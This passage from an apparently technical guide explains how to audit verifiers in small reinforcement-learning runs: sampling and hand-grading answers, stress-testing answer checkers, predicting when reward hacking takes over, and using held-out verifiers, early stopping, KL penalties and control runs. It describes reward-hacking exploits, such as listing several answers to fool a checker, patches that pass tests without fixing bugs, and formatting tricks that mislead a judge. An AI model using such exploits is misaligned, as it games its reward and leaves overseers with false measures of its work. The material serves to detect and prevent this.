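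The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, which commercial models normally receive before customers can fine-tune them. That training may reduce reward-seeking, or it may only teach the model that graders reward good behaviour. In the second case, a few dozen tasks with a flawed grader could change the model's predictions about what will score well, and the model would already be able to act on them.

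## How can a small training run be checked for reward errors?

A person can check every task in a ten-task training set, which is rarely practical with thousands. A good first step is to solve each task without looking at the answer key. That would have exposed the wrong keys in both the sail problem and the DNA problem, since neither answer satisfies the conditions of its problem. For coding tasks, a person can run the tests on a known correct program and a few deliberately faulty ones.

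### Grading the untrained model's answers

The next step is to test the verifier on answers the model actually gives. Before training, the team samples 100 answers to each task and groups those that reach the same result in the same way. A person then grades a few answers from each group without seeing the verifier's grades. With ten tasks and about ten groups per task, this takes a few hundred judgements instead of 1,000.

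Suppose the correct answer to a task is 1/2, and the samples look like this:

| Group of answers | Samples | Correct? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 30 | Yes | 30 |
| 0.5 | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| 1/3 | 45 | No | 0 |
| A list of possible answers that includes 1/2 | 6 | No | 6 |
| Other wrong or unfinished answers | 9 | No | 0 |

The checker rejects 10 of the 40 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 25%, and accepts 6 of the 60 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. These are rough estimates, with 95% confidence intervals of about 13–41% and 4–21%.

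Training would probably teach the model to list several options, because an answer that does so always earns the reward, while the other 94 answers earn it only 32% of the time. The rejected decimals matter less, because the model can learn to write fractions. Youden's J is 0.65, which seems good enough for training to work, but J doesn't reflect the difference between these errors, nor did it in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The audit should therefore record which kinds of answer the errors affect.

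Zhang's audit of the MBPP programming tasks, described earlier, used only 16 samples per task and missed reward errors on some hard tasks. The audit found no false positives on three tasks, yet more than half of their rewarded programs in training were false positives. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these tasks between one and four times in 16. Even four passes with no false positives are compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 60%. Hard tasks therefore need more samples.

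Hand grading can also contain mistakes. Zhang first classified 68.84% of the false positives as genuinely wrong programs, but two rounds of corrections lowered the figure by 21 percentage points.

### Exploits too rare to sample

Suppose an exploit appears once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 100 will miss it 99% of the time, but a run with a million rollouts would produce it about 100 times even if training never made it more common. At 1,024 rollouts per step, the exploit has a 64% chance of appearing within the first ten steps, and GRPO can reinforce it from then on.

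About 30,000 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing this exploit before training. Generating them takes little compute compared with a million rollouts, but nobody will read them all. A person looking for false positives needs to read only the accepted answers, and software can filter out the ordinary ones.

Another approach is to look for exploits deliberately. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had language models attack 49 software repair tasks by writing patches that pass the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs and succeeded on 35 of the 49 tasks at least once. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a task is safe, since a stronger model or another attempt may succeed.

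Rajan counted a patch as an exploit if it behaved differently from the official fix on any test input, so the count includes some harmless differences. With Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected a case mentioned in the task description on only 21.8% of tasks. Some apparent exploits were the official fix itself, and counting those would have raised Sonnet 4's rate to 28.6%.

Repairs to the tests also need checking. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of them failed on the official fix, so they would have replaced a false positive with a false negative. A language-model judge was little help. Rajan could run the code to check 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 were wrong. A new test should pass on a correct solution and fail on the exploit, and it is safest to run it on both.

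Repeating the audit several times during the run, starting early, is probably the best protection against whatever the first audit missed. An exploit is much easier to find once training has made it common. If it appears in 5% of answers, a fresh sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including it. Rad and colleagues also note that a verifier's error rates can change as the model changes.

### Testing the answer checker

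A team can test an answer checker without using a model. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) took 4,990 correct answers to mathematics problems, applied 43 kinds of rewriting, and ran the results through four widely used checkers, producing 307,420 verdicts.

Some of the rewritings, such as adding a full stop after 1/2, can't change an answer's meaning. If a checker rejects the result, that is certainly a false negative, and nobody has to grade it by hand. Others, such as adding 1 to a number, always change the meaning, so an acceptance is certainly a false positive. Xin counted errors only on the answer forms that each checker is claimed to handle, although deciding which forms those are takes some judgement.

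With the default settings of Math-Verify, a checker from Hugging Face, 93% of the false negatives involved spaces or punctuation. The checker could reject a correct answer just because a full stop or line break followed it. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers.

Another checker accepted every equivalent answer it could read, but returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. It also allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. On a task with the answer 12,345, it would reward 12,346 every time.

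These error rates don't predict how often a checker will fail in a particular run, because models don't use every form of answer equally often. But the method suits a small run, since a script can rewrite ten answer keys in every likely form and run them through the checker in minutes.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, suggests running a loose and a strict checker on the same answers, then reading those that only the loose one accepts. On 100 constructed answers, Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 that Ray counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the ten, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A stricter checker can therefore fail to reward correct answers in unexpected formats.

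If an audit finds more reward errors than the team can fix, the ones to fix first are those that reward a mistake the model makes on many tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this with a tiny network trained on single-digit multiplication. The checker accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the specific ones led to 90.9%, although both repairs removed the same number of errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. Measured reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

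### Predicting when hacking will take over

If a team already knows about an exploit, *SimHack* offers a way to predict when it will take over a run. The simulator uses three kinds of information:

- How often the untrained model solves, exploits or fails each task, estimated from up to 1,024 samples per task.
- The plan for the run, including the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.
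- Records of completed runs on the same tasks, from which it learns how rewarding a behaviour on one task affects behaviour on the others.

It then simulates the planned run many times without training a model.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B. They tested it on eight new training plans for Qwen3-4B, with ten real runs of each. All the runs used programming problems in which the model could pass by writing its own tests. The aim was to predict the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were exploits:

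| Method | Average error in the median step | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

For one of the eight plans, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached 50% in those runs. The researchers recorded the final step when that happened. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, still well below the 26.9% from five real runs.

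The untrained model's hacking rate was not enough to predict when hacking would take over. Hacking could take over sooner with more rollouts per task, since a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up. This is a concern for single-task runs, which may sample one task 1,000 times per step. Hacking also took over early when easy tasks came first. The researchers used the simulator to choose four task orders, and in real training hacking took over 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders.

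SimHack is probably not worth using for a small run. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves compute only when a team wants to compare several plans. It also needs a reliable detector for the exploit, so it can't be used for an exploit that nobody has identified. The tests used a pool of 992 problems, and the method may work differently with ten.

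### Held-out tests with a second verifier

After training, the model needs a test on new tasks, scored by a verifier that played no part in training. If the test tasks are a random sample of $m$ tasks from the intended source, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that

$$\text{true pass rate} \ge \text{measured pass rate} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2m}}$$

With 200 tasks, the margin is about 9 points, so a model that passes 80% of them should pass at least 71% of all such tasks. Halving the margin takes 800 tasks. The guarantee is cautious because it holds for any true pass rate. By comparison, the standard error of an 80% score on 200 tasks is only about 3 points.

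This margin accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen. A test that reuses the training verifier repeats that verifier's errors, however many tasks it includes. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, testing on 200 new prompts with the training verifier would have guaranteed an acceptance rate of at least about 91%, even though almost none of the answers were correct.

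More detailed logging wouldn't help either, since Moya and colleagues proved that no one can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. A person who reads the answers can do better because they know from other sources what is correct.

The second verifier should therefore share as little as possible with the first. It might use different tests, an answer key from another source and separate code for extracting answers. A second language-model judge is a weaker choice, since the same tricks may fool both. Zhang scored every model with the extra MBPP+ tests, which had no test in common with the original ones on 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks. Some of the extra tests were faulty, so someone still has to read the cases where the verifiers disagree.

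### Early stopping

Early stopping means keeping a copy of the model from before an exploit takes over. It can work when a model improves first and starts hacking later, as happened in the debate experiments with the judge alone. The same pattern appeared in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), where models learned to add extra brackets and made-up formatting tags that misled a language-model judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while true accuracy on GSM8K peaked early and then fell.

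Stopping too early can miss later gains, since the one-problem models kept improving long after their training accuracy had levelled off. The decision to stop should be based on the second verifier's results, using different tasks from those in the final test. Early stopping also helps little if hacking starts almost at once, as in many of the runs on 103 programming problems.

Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew when hacking began. Gradient size could therefore serve as a warning that takes little compute, but the proof by Moya and colleagues means that no such signal is reliable for every verifier.

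### KL penalties

Ackermann and colleagues compared a KL penalty with gradient regularization, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. The table shows true accuracy on GSM8K:

| Qwen2.5 model and reward | Untrained (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
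| 1.5B, rule-based checker | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 0.5B, rule-based checker | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model trained against a judge, but it lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points when the checker was rule-based. Gradient regularization did best in all four settings. However, the results for the larger model come from single runs, and gradient regularization could in principle favour a wrong solution if that solution is stable. Neither method appears to have been tested on a handful of tasks.

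A KL penalty doesn't distinguish good answers from exploits. As derived earlier, the optimum under the penalty keeps the untrained model's ratio of good answers to exploits among the answers the verifier accepts. In one of the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary training made the wrong answers rarer. A strong KL penalty stopped this, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty is therefore most useful when the verifier is easy to exploit and the untrained model rarely exploits it.

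### Adding a few varied tasks

Adding tasks dilutes a bad answer key, and it can also suppress an exploit directly if the model tries the exploit on tasks where it doesn't work. Li and colleagues showed this by varying how many of their 64 multiplication problems accepted the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but averaged 16% when all 64 problems accepted the same one, although one of the ten runs accounted for much of that average. The difference almost disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network, so it came from the problems sharing weights.

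Their analysis suggests, as a rough rule, that the other tasks make an exploit rarer if its success rate is lower than the model's overall pass rate. Suppose an exploit works on one task in ten and the model tries it equally often on all of them. The exploit then works 10% of the time, so it should become rarer once the model's overall pass rate is above 10%. If the model tries the exploit only on the flawed task, it works every time and the other nine tasks don't help.

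The best tasks to add are therefore similar enough that the model is likely to try the same shortcut, but have checks that reject it. Each new task needs its own audit, and adding tasks won't help if the judge has a flaw that the model can exploit on every task. The experiment also used a network with only about 100,000 parameters. At the highest learning rates, even wrong answers that earned reward on only one problem became more common.

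Debate with a critic and inoculation prompting, both described earlier, may limit the harm from a flaw that remains.

### Comparison runs

A higher score on a sound test shows that the model improved, but not that the reward's information about correctness was responsible. To find out, a team can repeat the run with the same tasks, number of steps and rule for choosing a checkpoint, changing only the reward:

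| Run | What its gain can include |
|---|---|
| Random reward | Effects of training that don't depend on which answers are correct |
| Format-only reward | The same effects, plus finishing answers and putting them where the grader looks |
| Real reward | All of these, plus learning from correctness |

The random reward should be given as often as the real one. One way to do this is to run the real verifier and shuffle its rewards within each group. If three of eight rollouts pass, three rollouts chosen at random get the reward. The advantages are then the same size as with the real reward, but unrelated to correctness.

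The real reward should beat two controls, a format-only reward and a random reward. On the sail problem, a format-only reward produced most of the gain on MATH500. Random rewards can do better than format-only ones, as they did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it is worth running both. Because results vary between seeds, three runs of each reward is a sensible minimum. The untrained model should also be tested with a good prompt, since prompting alone may produce part of the gain.

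If an audit has found a flaw in the verifier, the team can train one model with the original verifier and another with the repaired one. Scoring both models with the repaired verifier, as Zhang did, shows how much the flaw lowers performance.
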